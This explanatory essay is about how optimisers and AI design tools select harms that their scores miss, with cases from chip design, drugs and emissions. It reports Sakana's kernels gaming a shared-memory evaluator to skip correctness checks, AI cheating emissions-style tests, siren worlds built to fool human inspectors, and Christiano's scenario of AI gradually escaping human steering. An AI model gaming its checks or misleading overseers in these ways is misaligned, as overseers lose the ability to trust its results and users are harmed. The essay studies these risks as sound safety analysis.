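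The change had to pass Google's verification, and the TPU's designers confirmed that it was correct. A design tool that runs later in the process independently found the same saving, so the achievement was modest, but Google had good reason to trust it. AlphaEvolve wrote the change in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, so engineers could read it. Verilog also excludes Thompson's kind of trick, because the code AlphaEvolve rewrote describes logic and cannot specify that two cells interact through their electromagnetic fields.

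*ROVER* (Coward, Drane and Constantinides, 2024) narrows the domain further by improving circuits only through rewrites that preserve what the circuit computes, such as replacing multiplication by two with a shift of the digits. If every rewrite rule is sound, a bad search can produce a slow or bulky circuit but not a wrong one.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the first announcement, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. The post doesn't explain how engineers checked the circuit, or whether it is the one from 2025 described more enthusiastically. If engineers found the circuit hard to follow, they must have relied more on automatic verification and less on reading the design.

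### When the check shares a computer with the candidate

Automatic checks can be faulty. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Outside programmers quickly found that some of the results were false, and one who tried a kernel found it about three times slower than ordinary code. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

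Roughly, the scorer computed the right answer first and left it in memory. A kernel that did no work could then be given the same memory for its output, which would still hold the right answer. If a kernel that does the computation takes 3 milliseconds and the empty one takes 0.02, the scorer records a correct program that is 150 times faster.

This narrow optimiser exploited a weakness in its scoring through the machine it shared with the scorer. The candidates were programs, and running one could affect the memory the scorer relied on. The optimiser needed neither network access nor a plan concerning the outside world. The damage was mostly to Sakana's reputation, but anyone who used such a kernel in real software would have got wrong answers.

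Google avoided this problem in one of its kernel projects by giving AlphaEvolve less to change. The system could choose how to divide a large multiplication into smaller pieces, but it couldn't alter the arithmetic. It made an important kernel 23% faster. Google timed the candidates on real chips, so the physics of the chip affected the feedback, as in Thompson's experiment. However, the search could exploit that physics only to shorten the running time.

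### Radio chips that engineers can't read

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design chips for wireless communication. The group starts from what a chip must do and works backwards to a design (Princeton University, 2025). Some parts are flat metal shapes that guide and filter signals. The search divides an area into a grid and decides which tiles to fill with metal, so the result looks like a QR code. A grid of 18 × 18 tiles allows 2<sup>324</sup> layouts, or about 3 × 10<sup>97</sup>.

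In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said of AI-designed layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." When a layout fails, engineers have no established way to find out why. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) asked whether a language model could help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as text, without a calculator or other tools. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but came within 15% of the intended frequency for only three of the eight layouts that a search had designed.

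Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven failed designs and let it change up to twelve tiles in each, with five simulations to test its ideas. All seven improved, and five met their specification. In one case the model changed only two tiles, which disconnected a metal plate from the ground and joined it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. That looks like some understanding of the layout. But they didn't compare the model with a simple search that had the same limits, so it isn't clear how much the understanding contributed to the five successes.

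Designers may also have some choice in how strange a design is. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a paper by Sengupta's group on amplifiers whose style designers can control, from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive".

A layout that nobody understands isn't necessarily dangerous. A plain metal shape has no memory, so it can't pass a thousand tests and then behave differently, and engineers can measure its response across the frequencies they care about. With a digital circuit, an engineer may understand every line of the code and still be unable to test every state. A circuit that stores just 64 bits has 2<sup>64</sup> possible states, or about 18 billion billion, far too many to test one at a time.

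With the metal shapes, trouble is more likely to come from the simulator. A search scored in simulation will favour layouts that the simulator overrates, and those may perform worse than predicted when built. Thompson's circuit had the opposite weakness, since it worked on the real chip but depended on that chip's peculiarities.

### A fast chip that passes every functional test

Suppose that an optimiser has made part of a processor smaller and faster, and that it gives the right answer in every functional test. It might still fail on an input that nobody tried. Intel's Pentium processor had this problem in 1994, when missing entries in a table made it divide some numbers wrongly. Intel estimated that this affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A billion random tests would have had roughly a 90% chance of missing the error:

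(1 − 1/9,000,000,000)<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.89.

Human engineers made that mistake. Chip companies now also use equivalence checking, which proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. It works well for a small arithmetic circuit like Google's but less well for a whole processor, and the proof covers the circuit's logic, not the physical chip.

Standard verification handles temperature well. Engineers calculate how long signals take at the extremes of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, and then test finished chips. Thompson likewise proposed scoring each of his circuits on about ten chips kept at different temperatures.

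Leaks of private data are much easier to miss. Suppose a circuit compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, and it is faster on average than a circuit that checks all eight letters. But an attacker who times it can find the letters one by one, with at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion. An optimiser scored on average speed would select the leaky circuit, which makes the leak a *selected harm*, one that is in the design because the search favoured it.

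A test that compares only answers can't detect this leak. Makers of bank card chips test for such leaks separately, but ordinary functional verification doesn't. Human designers made a similar mistake with Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws disclosed in 2018. Shortcuts that made processors faster also let programs work out data they had no permission to read.

Transistors slow down as they age, and current gradually wears out thin wires. Engineers model these effects, leave a safety margin, and stress sample chips with heat and high voltage to speed up the wear. This works reasonably well as long as the optimiser has to respect the margin. Suppose a signal has 1 nanosecond to arrive and takes 0.90. If ageing slows it by 8%, it takes 0.97 and still arrives in time. An optimiser rewarded only for saving area might switch to smaller transistors, so that the signal takes 0.96 nanoseconds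 when the chip is new. The chip would pass the same functional tests, but after the same ageing the signal would take 1.04 nanoseconds, and the chip would start making errors years after people had bought it.

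## Side effects that the score does not measure

The circuit that leaks a password and the chip that fails after a few years both have flaws that the scored tests don't detect. The search favoured these flaws because they made the circuit faster or smaller. A high-scoring design can also have a flaw by chance, which is usually much less worrying.

Let S(x) be the score of a design x, and H(x) the harm that comes from using it. The formal criterion depends only on S, so H is an unscored side effect. For the cancer program, H might be a rare allergy that is there by chance, because it has nothing to do with how the molecule kills cancer cells. It might instead be heart damage, and if the molecule works by attacking something that heart cells also need, the harm tends to increase with the score. A poisoner could also pick the most harmful of the high-scoring molecules. The heart damage and the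 poisoner's choice are both selected harm, although only the poisoner wants anyone to get hurt.

### Picking one design out of a million

Suppose that S and H each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search scores a million random designs and keeps the best, whose score will be about 4.9 on average. If ρ is the correlation between score and harm, and the two are jointly normal, a design with score s has an expected harm of

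E[H | S = s] = ρs.

If score and harm are uncorrelated, picking the highest-scoring of a million designs does not select for harm, so the winner's expected harm is 0, the same as for a design picked at random. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected harm rises to 0.3 × 4.9 ≈ 1.5.

A hostile chooser can do much more damage. Suppose it keeps the top 1% of designs by score, which is 10,000 designs, and picks the most harmful one. Even if score and harm are uncorrelated, its harm will be about 3.9, the average maximum of 10,000 draws.

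The averages understate the difference. If we call a design dangerous when H is above 3, about one random design in 740 is dangerous, and the chances compare as follows:

| Rule for choosing the design | Expected harm | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, correlation 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Best score, correlation 0.3 | 1.5 | about 5% |
| Most harmful of the top 1% by score, correlation 0 | 3.9 | over 99.99% |

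So a modest correlation makes a dangerous result about 40 times as likely, though still fairly unlikely, while a hostile chooser makes it practically certain. The hostile chooser's design scores lower as a result, only about 2.7 on average, so somebody with an equally good search of their own could notice that much better designs were available.

The correlation can also be negative. The cancer program's score includes the fraction of healthy cells that the molecule leaves unharmed, so molecules with high scores are probably less toxic in general. With a correlation of −0.3, the expected harm is −1.5, and the search finds a drug that is safer on average than a random pick, even though the score does not measure safety in patients.

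### What the bell curves leave out

In this model, searching harder adds harm only slowly. Searching a billion designs instead of a million raises the best score to about 6.1, and the expected harm from 1.5 to 1.8. The increase is small because extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. They are often more common in real harm. If one design in a million would kill a million people and the others are harmless, designs kill one person each on average, but someone who tests a few thousand of them will almost certainly find no danger.

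The correlation between score and harm across all designs can also be close to zero when the two are connected only among the best designs. Imagine that 100 of a million designs for a generator use an unstable reaction, which adds 6 to the score and 10 to the harm. The correlation across all million designs is only about 0.006. But the best of those 100 designs scores about 8.5, while the best of the rest scores about 4.9, so the search will almost always pick an unstable one. An engineer who examined 1,000 random designs beforehand would have a 90% chance of seeing no unstable ones. I think this is the most important gap in the model, because people run large searches to find unusual designs that score far above the rest.

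Other omissions make the model overstate the harm. Zero on its harm scale means average harm, and the candidates in a real search are rarely random. Chemists may start from a family of molecules that people have taken safely for decades. If harm in that family averages −3 on the same scale, a correlation of 0.3 between score and harm raises the winner's expected harm to about −1.5, which is still safer than a random molecule. This protection lasts only while the search stays close to that family.

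The model also includes only one kind of harm, while a real product can cause many. With 20 independent kinds of harm, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, even if none of them is correlated with the score.

### The fusion generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, tells a well-known story about an unscored side effect. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as requested. He shares the plans online, and soon everybody has cheap, clean power.

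The user never thinks to ask GPT-N whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would answer that it could, but nothing in the request calls for that information. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

The physics is doubtful. One commenter pointed out that a bomb-maker needs not only a design but also the materials and a large amount of electricity, which would attract attention. But the argument requires only that some useful design has a dangerous property its user doesn't ask about.

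In the model's terms, the harm is probably correlated with the score, since a small machine that releases a lot of energy is more likely than most machines to make a bomb. Another commenter described a less obvious kind of selection, in which 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, and the other 1% would publish. A language model that imitates published articles would then write like the inventors who hadn't noticed the problem, because its training data would leave out the careful ones, even though nobody intended that.

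Wentworth concludes from the story that limiting an AI system to actions people can undo doesn't help much, because they can't take back information once it has spread. He also argues that a tool is only as safe as its operator. This is usually fine for a table saw, because the danger is obvious. But powerful AI is attractive mainly because it can solve problems too complicated for people, and those are the problems where people are least likely to know what to ask. He points out that some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, so a designer can sometimes deal with a danger once for every user.

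A critic in the comments under *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* replied that nothing is guaranteed to be safe, and that nobody sensible claims tools are. The usual claim, the critic said, is that a tool doesn't work against its users, which removes one class of risks. The critic wanted a reason to think that the remaining risk is large.

Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and next to each other. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A designer has to get a precaution like this right only once, whereas relying on users to be careful risks a mistake with every use.

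The critic thought this was too strong, because accident rates have been falling for centuries and accidents might become rare enough that their total stays small. As a made-up example, if users make a disastrous mistake 0.1 times a year on average, the expected total over 50 years is five, and the chance of avoiding them all is under 1%. If the rate starts at the same level but halves every year, the expected total is only 0.2, and the chance of ever having one is about 18%. Both patterns are possible, but accident rates usually fall because people learn from accidents. This works well for landing gear but badly for a bomb design, because everyone still has the plans after the first explosion.

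Several readers also objected that the story is about misuse, since the AI did what its user wanted and other people built the bombs. The story involves both an accident and misuse, because the user overlooks the danger and other people then use his plans to build bombs. Restricting access to GPT-N would stop people from asking it for a bomb, and Wentworth agrees that this is necessary. But even if only a small group of well-meaning users had access, they could ask for a generator and overlook the same danger.

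### Is this just the ordinary problem of invention?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth whether GPT-N had anything to do with the story. In his alternative version, a human inventor works on the generator for years, succeeds, and publishes the plans without thinking of bombs. Byrnes argued that if this version is equally good, the problem has mundane remedies. Inventors could have compulsory training in anticipating unexpected consequences, structured interviews, and a red team, a group that looks for ways the invention could cause harm.

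Byrnes thought that neither this nor anything else could solve the problem completely, because an AI system, like a person, will never know everything and may overlook things. But he was hopeful that people could build AI systems less prone to wishful thinking and laziness than most inventors are.

Wentworth largely agreed that the AI wasn't essential. He argued that as a system becomes able to design machines further beyond what people can reason about, somebody or something has to become equally good at noticing what is wrong with those machines.

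I think Byrnes is right about what kind of problem this is, and for most products his remedies are probably enough. But his human inventor differs from the user of GPT-N in one way that matters. Somebody who has spent years on a fusion generator has seen prototypes fail and knows roughly what happens when too much energy comes out at once. A user who receives the finished plans in an afternoon has learned none of this. So an optimiser can weaken an ordinary safeguard simply by being fast, without its designs being any worse than a person's. (Whether it would help to have the AI suggest the missing question is a matter for human review.)

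### A forgotten value and an attractive trap

Asking one question would have exposed the danger in the fusion story, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. Its user forgot to include in his criterion whether his mother was alive, so her death had no effect on the machine's selection of an explosion. Anyone who looked at the result would see at once what was missing. Adding "alive" would rule out that explosion, but she could still lose her legs in a smaller one.

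In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the counterfactual oracle, describes a problem that is harder to detect. He imagines an evil superintelligent AI that people have confined. It may only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors, along with a way to bring each one about. It must do this honestly, so it can choose only which futures to present.

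The AI would use that freedom to design a *siren world*, one that looks irresistibly attractive while hiding as much suffering as possible. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI can hide a lot. In Armstrong's example, the world looks strange at first, but the inspector slowly seems to learn more about his own values from it. Each doubt he raises leads to another pleasing discovery. Asking more questions doesn't help him much, because the AI designed the world with his questions in mind.

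Armstrong then argues that a siren world could arise without an evil AI to build it. If siren worlds are possible, they are already among the candidates, and a large enough search for the most attractive future could find one. He worries even more about *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but are as good as possible at impressing an inspector. A really good world would rarely come top in such a search, because its people have more important things to do than prove to an observer that they are happy. In a comment, he compares a group of independent, happy people with a group of puppets whose controller can make them do or appear to feel anything. Whatever an outside observer measures, a high score is easier to get with the puppets.

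Extra checks can make it harder for a misleading result to pass, but a search that optimises for approval will also optimise for passing those checks. If approval depends on an automatic summary, a deeper automatic test and a short human inspection, the search will look for something that passes all three.

Armstrong's remedy is to optimise less. We could decide what would count as acceptable and choose at random among the acceptable worlds. Suppose that one candidate in a billion is a trap that beats every honest candidate, and that one in 10,000 is acceptable, including all of the traps. The chance of ending up with a trap is then:

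| Number of candidates searched | Take the highest score | Take a random acceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.001% |
| 1 trillion | nearly 100% | 0.001% |

The random choice stays equally safe however large the search is, because traps remain rare among the acceptable candidates, but it passes over the best honest designs. Armstrong also suggests limiting the candidates to the results of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. This gives 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33.5 million, possible futures, few enough that a trap is unlikely to be among them. This method fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspectors.

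One commenter doubted that any of this could happen, because nobody has the computing power to search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan, glance at them and approve. That seems a realistic worry about a system that plans. It applies much less to a search for molecules, because a molecule can't persuade a chemist to approve it. But if passing a particular laboratory test is part of the score, the search can still find molecules that pass without having the property the test is meant to detect. Keeping the test out of the search avoids this problem, but if people rerun the search after each failure until a candidate passes, the test becomes part of the selection criterion.

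The same commenter compared marketing worlds with overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. Armstrong thought the ideas were close but not identical. An overfitted model has learned the noise in its data, whereas a search that finds a marketing world has worked as specified, but was specified to find a world that wins approval rather than a good one.

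### Many systems, each with an easy measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, considers a whole society that relies on systems that are good at getting whatever people can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than safety. Reports fall if there is less crime, but they also fall if victims stop reporting it. Christiano thinks that machine learning will widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want, and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

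Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, took this to be a claim about narrow systems that aren't agents, and he was sceptical. He argued that powerful narrow tools usually do more good than harm. A search engine, for example, helps people understand the world even though it optimises something fairly simple. People also tend to stop technologies that are clearly hurting them. To hide the true crime rate for years against determined opposition, a system would have to anticipate journalists, surveys and courts. That takes general reasoning and planning, so the danger would come from a misaligned agent rather than a narrow optimiser.

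Ngo also doubted that the pressure to optimise would be very strong. He would have liked politicians to try harder to raise economic growth, which is easy to measure. He saw no reason why millions of systems with different simple goals should all push society in the same direction. Their effects might mostly cancel out.

Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. He had in mind systems that understand the world in detail. People find these systems by trial and error, keeping whichever ones produce good measurements. Companies and governments with measurable goals tend to outcompete the others and control more and more of the world's resources. He accepted that people might benefit enormously, but he worried that human reasoning, which now does nearly all the steering, would gradually lose influence to reasoning that serves other goals. Ngo later added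 a note that he no longer fully endorsed his section on the argument, because it had answered a claim that Christiano didn't intend to make.

We can use the normal model to check whether the harms from many optimisers cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 optimisers each choose the best of a million designs, and that their harms all fall on one shared thing, such as a river, and add up. If harm is uncorrelated with every score, the expected total is 0 and the typical deviation is about √1,000 ≈ 32, so Ngo is right in that case. If harm has a correlation of 0.3 with each score, the expected total is nearly 1,500, with a typical deviation of about 30. The systems don't need a common plan for this to happen, only scores that omit the same thing, as when a thousand factories are each scored on output but not on what they put in the water.

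People could still notice that the river was dirty and change the scores. Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to train a system on from the slower, more expensive ones that people use to decide whether to keep it. A system trained on daily crime reports has not been trained to distort the results of a yearly survey of victims, so people should be able to see the problem in the survey. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers will try to train systems on whatever customers judge them by. He thought it was quite realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans for this training.

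Ngo thought that Facebook's news feed steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast, and said that improving the feed wouldn't turn it into something that competes with human planning. He saw more danger in a system that tests changes on many users and keeps those with the best long-term results, because that process selects for effects on the world.

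Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the original post, pressed Christiano on how bad things would get. Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining machines that openly kill people, at least not at first. He thought developers could probably avoid this by having systems do only what should lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He feared that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for people to follow. Shulman asked why such a system wouldn't tamper with the camera. Christiano thought an attempt would usually leave early signs that a weaker AI could recognise, but he expected this protection to fail eventually.

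Shulman also considered the halfway stage unstable. He thought people with AI systems fairly well aligned with their wishes would use them to undo harms such as manipulative click-chasing, and that people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a point of no return that depended on resistance from the systems themselves. By then, he said, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose rolling back the changes. A thousand factory optimisers wouldn't resist a new scoring rule, although their owners might. But the harm from such systems can be permanent by its nature, as when everyone has already downloaded a bomb design.

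## Designs that cause cancer or other slow harm

People may never find out that a design causes cancer, whereas they learn that a generator design is dangerous the first time somebody turns such a generator into a bomb. Cancer usually appears years after the exposure that caused it, many people get it without that exposure, and a drug trial is far too small to reveal a modest added risk.

### What a clean trial leaves possible

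Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them gets a certain disease, one so rare that hardly anybody gets it without the drug. If the drug gives each person a chance p of the disease, the chance that all 3,000 escape is

(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−3,000p</sup>.

If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of showing no cases. At any higher risk, more than 95% of such trials would show at least one. This is the statistical rule of three, which says that after no cases among n people, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. If ten million people then take the drug, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 cases. That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the trial result is also consistent with a harmless drug.

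Trials follow far fewer people for long periods. ICH, the body that writes shared guidelines for drug regulators, has a guideline on how many patients to study before a drug for long-term use is approved. It considers 300 to 600 patients adequate for most delayed effects, with about 100 of them treated for a year. If none of those 100 people has a particular harmful effect, the risk could still be as high as 3%. The guideline is designed to detect delayed effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients, which excludes a risk of 1 in 1,000.

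The delay before cancers appear widens the gap. Many tumours take ten years or more to appear, and mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, typically takes 20 to 50. Suppose a trial lasts long enough for only 2% of the cancers a drug will eventually cause to appear. If none of its 3,000 participants develops cancer, the trial rules out only a risk of these early cancers above 1 in 1,000. The eventual risk could be fifty times higher, or 1 in 20, and half a million of the ten million users could develop cancer.

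### Cancers that would have happened anyway

So far we have assumed that the disease has no other cause, but about one in three people in the United States gets cancer at some point, according to a statement by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that The Hospitalist quoted in 2018. Imagine a trial that gives 3,000 older people the drug and another 3,000 a placebo. If 1% of each group gets cancer each year for reasons unrelated to the drug, each group will have about 60 cancers after two years. The difference between the groups will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(60 + 60) ≈ 11. A drug that gave one person in 1,000 cancer during the trial would add three cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

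A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an added risk δ on top of a background risk p:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p)/δ².

If 2% of people would get cancer anyway and the design adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, the required sample size, n, is about 308,000. Without those background cancers, 3,000 people would nearly always be enough to produce a case.

Rare cancers are much easier to trace than common ones. Eight extra cases of breast cancer in women of sixty would go unnoticed, but eight cases of an unusual vaginal cancer in young women were enough for doctors in Boston to find a cause in 1971. They linked the cancer to DES, a hormone that seven of the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy. Even so, doctors had already been prescribing DES to pregnant women for about thirty years.

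Once a drug is on sale, researchers can study millions of patients, enough to detect a small rise in cancer, but it is hard to tell whether the drug caused it. Among ten million users, about 3.3 million would get cancer anyway, so 10,000 extra cases would raise the total by only 0.3%. People who take a drug also differ from people who don't in age, income and health, and any of these differences can change cancer rates by much more than 0.3%.

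### A cheaper way to make valsartan

The production of valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, illustrates these difficulties. In November 2011, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer of the drug's active ingredient, approved a new production process. It wanted a higher yield and lower costs, according to the FDA's warning letter to the company, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018). The company didn't adequately assess whether the new process could create mutagenic impurities, which damage DNA and can cause cancer.

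*Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity* describes the likely chemistry. The new solvent contained a little dimethylamine, or broke down into it, and one production step gave off nitrous acid. The two combine:

(CH<sub>3</sub>)<sub>2</sub>NH + HNO<sub>2</sub> → (CH<sub>3</sub>)<sub>2</sub>N–NO + H<sub>2</sub>O.

The first product is N-nitrosodimethylamine, or NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Some of it stayed in the drug.

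Nobody at the company was looking for NDMA, but it showed up in tests for leftover solvents. These tests produce a chromatogram, a graph on which each substance appears as a peak. On June 6, 2018, a customer complained of an unknown peak, which turned out to be NDMA. The company told FDA inspectors that it had already known of a peak there and had dismissed it as noise. Its records from 2012 show at least one unidentified peak in the same area. The recalls began in July 2018, and by the end of August they covered more than half of the valsartan products on the US market.

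The company's share of the blame is less clear than the warning letter suggests. The company argued that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice, and the FDA disagreed. But three months earlier, two of the agency's leaders, Gottlieb and Woodcock, had written in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* that neither regulators nor industry fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. They added that an inspection wouldn't have found it, because manufacturers test for the impurities they expect. Brennan (2018) reported in *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* that FDA inspectors did find quality defects at the plant in 2016 and 2017. The two positions can be reconciled, because the company could have asked what an unexplained peak was without the unusual foresight needed to predict NDMA.

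The 2011 change may also be only part of the explanation. The FDA found NDMA in batches the company made with another process, which didn't use the new solvent. It criticised the company for not checking whether shared equipment or reused solvent had spread the contamination.

### How many cancers did it cause?

The FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* lists up to 20.19 micrograms of NDMA in a tablet of the highest strength. The agency considers up to 0.096 micrograms a day reasonably safe over a lifetime, so the worst tablets had about 210 times that amount. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes.

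We can roughly reproduce this figure. Regulators set such limits so that a lifetime of exposure should add about one cancer per 100,000 people. If the risk is proportional to the total dose, 210 times the limit for four years of a 70-year life adds

210 × 4/70 = 12 cancers per 100,000 people,

or one in about 8,300. European regulators assumed six years at the highest dose and arrived at 22 extra cancers per 100,000 people, as *Hypertension trials update* reports. These are calculations from animal experiments, and nobody has counted the patients. In the FDA's *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue*, from 2019, the agency stressed that the real risk was probably much lower, because most patients took less NDMA than that. It also couldn't say how many people had taken contaminated tablets, partly because the bottles didn't always show which batch they came from.

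No trial could check the FDA's estimate. By the formula above, detecting an added risk of 1 in 8,000 on top of a background risk of one in three would take about 223 million people in each group, followed for the rest of their lives.

Researchers have instead compared patients' records. The German study *N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and the Risk of Cancer* (2021) covered 780,871 people who had filled a prescription for valsartan. It found no link between contaminated tablets and cancer overall, but people who had received those tablets had a 16% higher rate of liver cancer. A larger French study, *N‐nitrosodimethylamine‐Contaminated Valsartan and Risk of Cancer* (2022), covered 1.4 million people. It also found no overall increase, but a 12% higher rate of liver cancer and a 10% higher rate of melanoma. It estimated these increases at 3.7 extra liver cancers and 5.8 extra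 melanomas per 100,000 people per year.

If NDMA caused all of those, four years of exposure would add about 38 cancers per 100,000 people, three times the FDA's worst case. Either the FDA's estimate was too low or something else explains part of the increase. Both studies looked at several kinds of cancer, which makes a chance finding more likely, and a few years is a short time for a tumour to develop. The liver cancer finding is the more convincing of the two, because it appears in both studies and NDMA causes liver tumours in laboratory animals.

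Insurance records from South Korea show how easily these comparisons can mislead. In one analysis of matched patients, those who took contaminated generic valsartan had a 17% higher rate of cancer than those who took the original brand. But patients whose generic valsartan was clean also had a 14% higher rate, so most of the increase seems to come from some other difference between people who take generics and people who take the brand. That is harder to argue for prostate cancer, where the rate was 17% higher with the contaminated tablets and 4% higher with the clean ones.

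Eight years after the recalls, researchers still disagree about whether the tablets caused a detectable number of cancers. They know about the problem only because of a chemical test. If the customer had also dismissed the peak as noise, researchers would probably never have discovered the problem from patients' records.

No AI system took part in the company's decision, but an optimiser could easily have made the same one. Chemists already use optimisers to choose solvents and temperatures that increase yield. If the formal criterion had been yield and cost, the search would have favoured the new process for the same reasons the managers did. A toxicity check on the product might not have helped, because valsartan itself wasn't the carcinogen. The danger came from the manufacturing process, which isn't part of a domain that contains only finished molecules.

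### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Unlike Huahai, which didn't measure the harm, Volkswagen knew how regulators would measure its cars' emissions and kept them low only during the test. From about 2008, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but weakened them on the road, where some cars gave off up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software before US regulators exposed it in September 2015.

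Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from 482,000 cars sold in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths. A later study attributed about 1,200 early deaths across Europe to the affected cars sold in Germany. As with valsartan, these figures come from multiplying an exposure by a known risk. Nobody could identify the 59 individual deaths among the more than two million that occur in the United States every year.

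Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, argues in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that an AI system could cheat on an emissions test as Volkswagen's engineers did, but without knowing that it was cheating. Suppose somebody asks it for engine software with the best possible performance that still passes the test. A human engineer couldn't write the cheat without realising what it was, but the AI system "won't have a conception of the box" that it is thinking outside of. Schneier adds that the results would please everyone at the company, and that people might never discover what the software did because they often can't tell how an AI system reached its answer.

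The argument is easy to check with made-up numbers. Let performance be 100 with weak pollution controls and 90 with strong ones, and let 1% of driving resemble the official test. Software that always uses the strong controls scores 90. Software that uses them only when driving resembles the test scores

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 90 = 99.9,

and it passes the test as well. The optimiser needs no idea of what a test is. It needs only an input that differs between the test and the road, such as the angle of the steering wheel, and a search good enough to make use of it. The extra pollution is a selected harm, because weakening the controls is what raises the score.

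Schneier accepts that people could forbid this trick, since everybody now knows about it, but he expects others that nobody has anticipated. He also concedes that most of the real world is too ambiguous for an AI system to optimise in this way, which he regards as a short-term defence. That defence is weak for engine software, because its inputs, outputs and test are all numbers.

His claim that the system wouldn't understand what it was doing fits a narrow optimiser better than it fits today's language models. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Volkswagen's cheat. The model might write the same cheat and describe it accurately in its reasoning, as OpenAI's agents described their attack on Hugging Face.

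The worry about opaque software also seems a little overstated. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence against Volkswagen by driving its cars with measuring instruments on board, without reading the code. The European Union has since added road tests to its rules. Understanding a design matters less when people can measure its harm directly under ordinary conditions. But no instrument can quickly show whether a molecule will cause cancer in twenty years.

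### Molecules that only look good to the scorer

Chemists who search for drugs by computer usually can't make and test every candidate, so they score candidates with a second model that predicts how each would behave. The search can then find molecules that the model overrates. Renz and colleagues tested this in 2019, roughly as follows:

1. They took molecules that laboratories had already tested against a particular protein, and divided the results into two halves.
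2. They trained one model on the first half to predict which molecules would work, and used it as the scorer.
3. They trained two more models as controls, one on the same half with a different random start and the other on the second half.
4. They let a molecule generator search for high scores, and watched all three models.

If the generator had been finding molecules that worked, the three scores should have risen together. Instead, the scorer's predictions rose well above those of the controls, because the generator was partly exploiting quirks of one model and its data. In the same paper, a trivial program that added a carbon atom to known molecules scored nearly perfectly on several standard measures of how new and realistic a generator's output is.

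Langevin and colleagues challenged the main result in 2022. They showed that the three models disagreed about the original molecules before any search began, and that better predictive models could close the gap. On this view, the fault was in the scorers rather than the generators. This suggests that the problem can be reduced where chemists have plenty of data, but it also implies that exploitation will be worst for properties that models predict badly.

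In 2025, Yoshizawa and colleagues proposed a method that uses a prediction only for molecules similar enough to the model's training data. It adjusts the required similarity for each property so that the search still has some molecules to choose from. In a test on a cancer drug target, the method produced molecules with good and reliable predictions, including an approved drug. The drawback is that the search stays closer to what chemists already know, and they often want an optimiser to go beyond that.

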